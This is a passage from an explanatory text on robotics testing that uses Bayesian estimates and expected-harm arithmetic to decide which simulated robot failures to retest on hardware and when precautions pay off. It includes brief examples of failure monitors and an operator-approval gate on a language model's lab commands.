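Pooling all kinds of failure can also mislead. *Memory Without Curation* notes that pooling treats different tasks as interchangeable. Suppose the two failures that recurred were reaches for the wrong object and the six that didn't were slipping grasps. Starting each kind from a = b = 1, the expected rate is 3 ÷ 4 = 75% for wrong objects and 1 ÷ 8 = 13% for slips. These estimates are rough, but they can already change what the team does next. In the earlier example, ten more trials cost $83 and a confirmed failure is worth $500, so testing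 another candidate pays if its chance of recurring is above 17%, regardless of the money already spent on simulation. The team should therefore keep testing wrong-object failures and stop testing slips, unless a particular slip would be unusually harmful.

### Do unconfirmed failures count for anything?

One view is that a failure nobody has reproduced should be given no weight. A search can produce as many simulated failures as computing time allows, and a single modeling error, such as a faulty basket wall, can account for hundreds of them. If teams got credit for such failures, those with the least accurate simulators would get the most. Acting on false alarms also does harm. Li and colleagues cite a simulated study of monitors that stop a robot when they detect a failure. Even if a monitor caught every failure instantly, the unnecessary resets would outweigh its benefits once false alarms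 exceeded 2% to 3%. An actual monitor with a 7.25% false alarm rate did worse than never intervening.

The opposite view is that an untested failure has not been refuted, and that some tests are impossible. Nobody can run 20 trials in which a robot drops a container of acid, and a surrogate may not behave enough like the acid. Some laboratories already act on simulated failures without confirming them. In Li and colleagues' system for trapped-ion experiments, a language model's command reaches the equipment only after a simulated run has stayed within set limits or an operator has approved the command. A false alarm there takes a few minutes of someone's attention, while a real failure could damage the equipment.

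Each view is right for a different decision. A count of the real failures a search found should include only the confirmed ones, with the unconfirmed ones listed separately. A decision about a precaution should also consider unconfirmed failures, with the harm from each discounted by the chance that it is real. If a simulated failure would cause $20,000 of harm a year on hardware, and 10% of similar failures have reproduced there, the expected harm is $2,000 a year. A speed limit that prevents the failure and costs $1,000 a year is then worth having, even though the failure is probably an artifact of the simulator.

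The 10% estimate is the weak point, because nobody has measured how often a class of failures recurs on hardware if the whole class is impossible to test there. Without a measured rate, a large enough harm can justify almost any precaution. The team can improve the estimate by testing milder versions, such as the same container filled with water. It should also check whether the precaution is still worthwhile at half the estimated rate, which in this example is 5%, the point where the precaution only breaks even.
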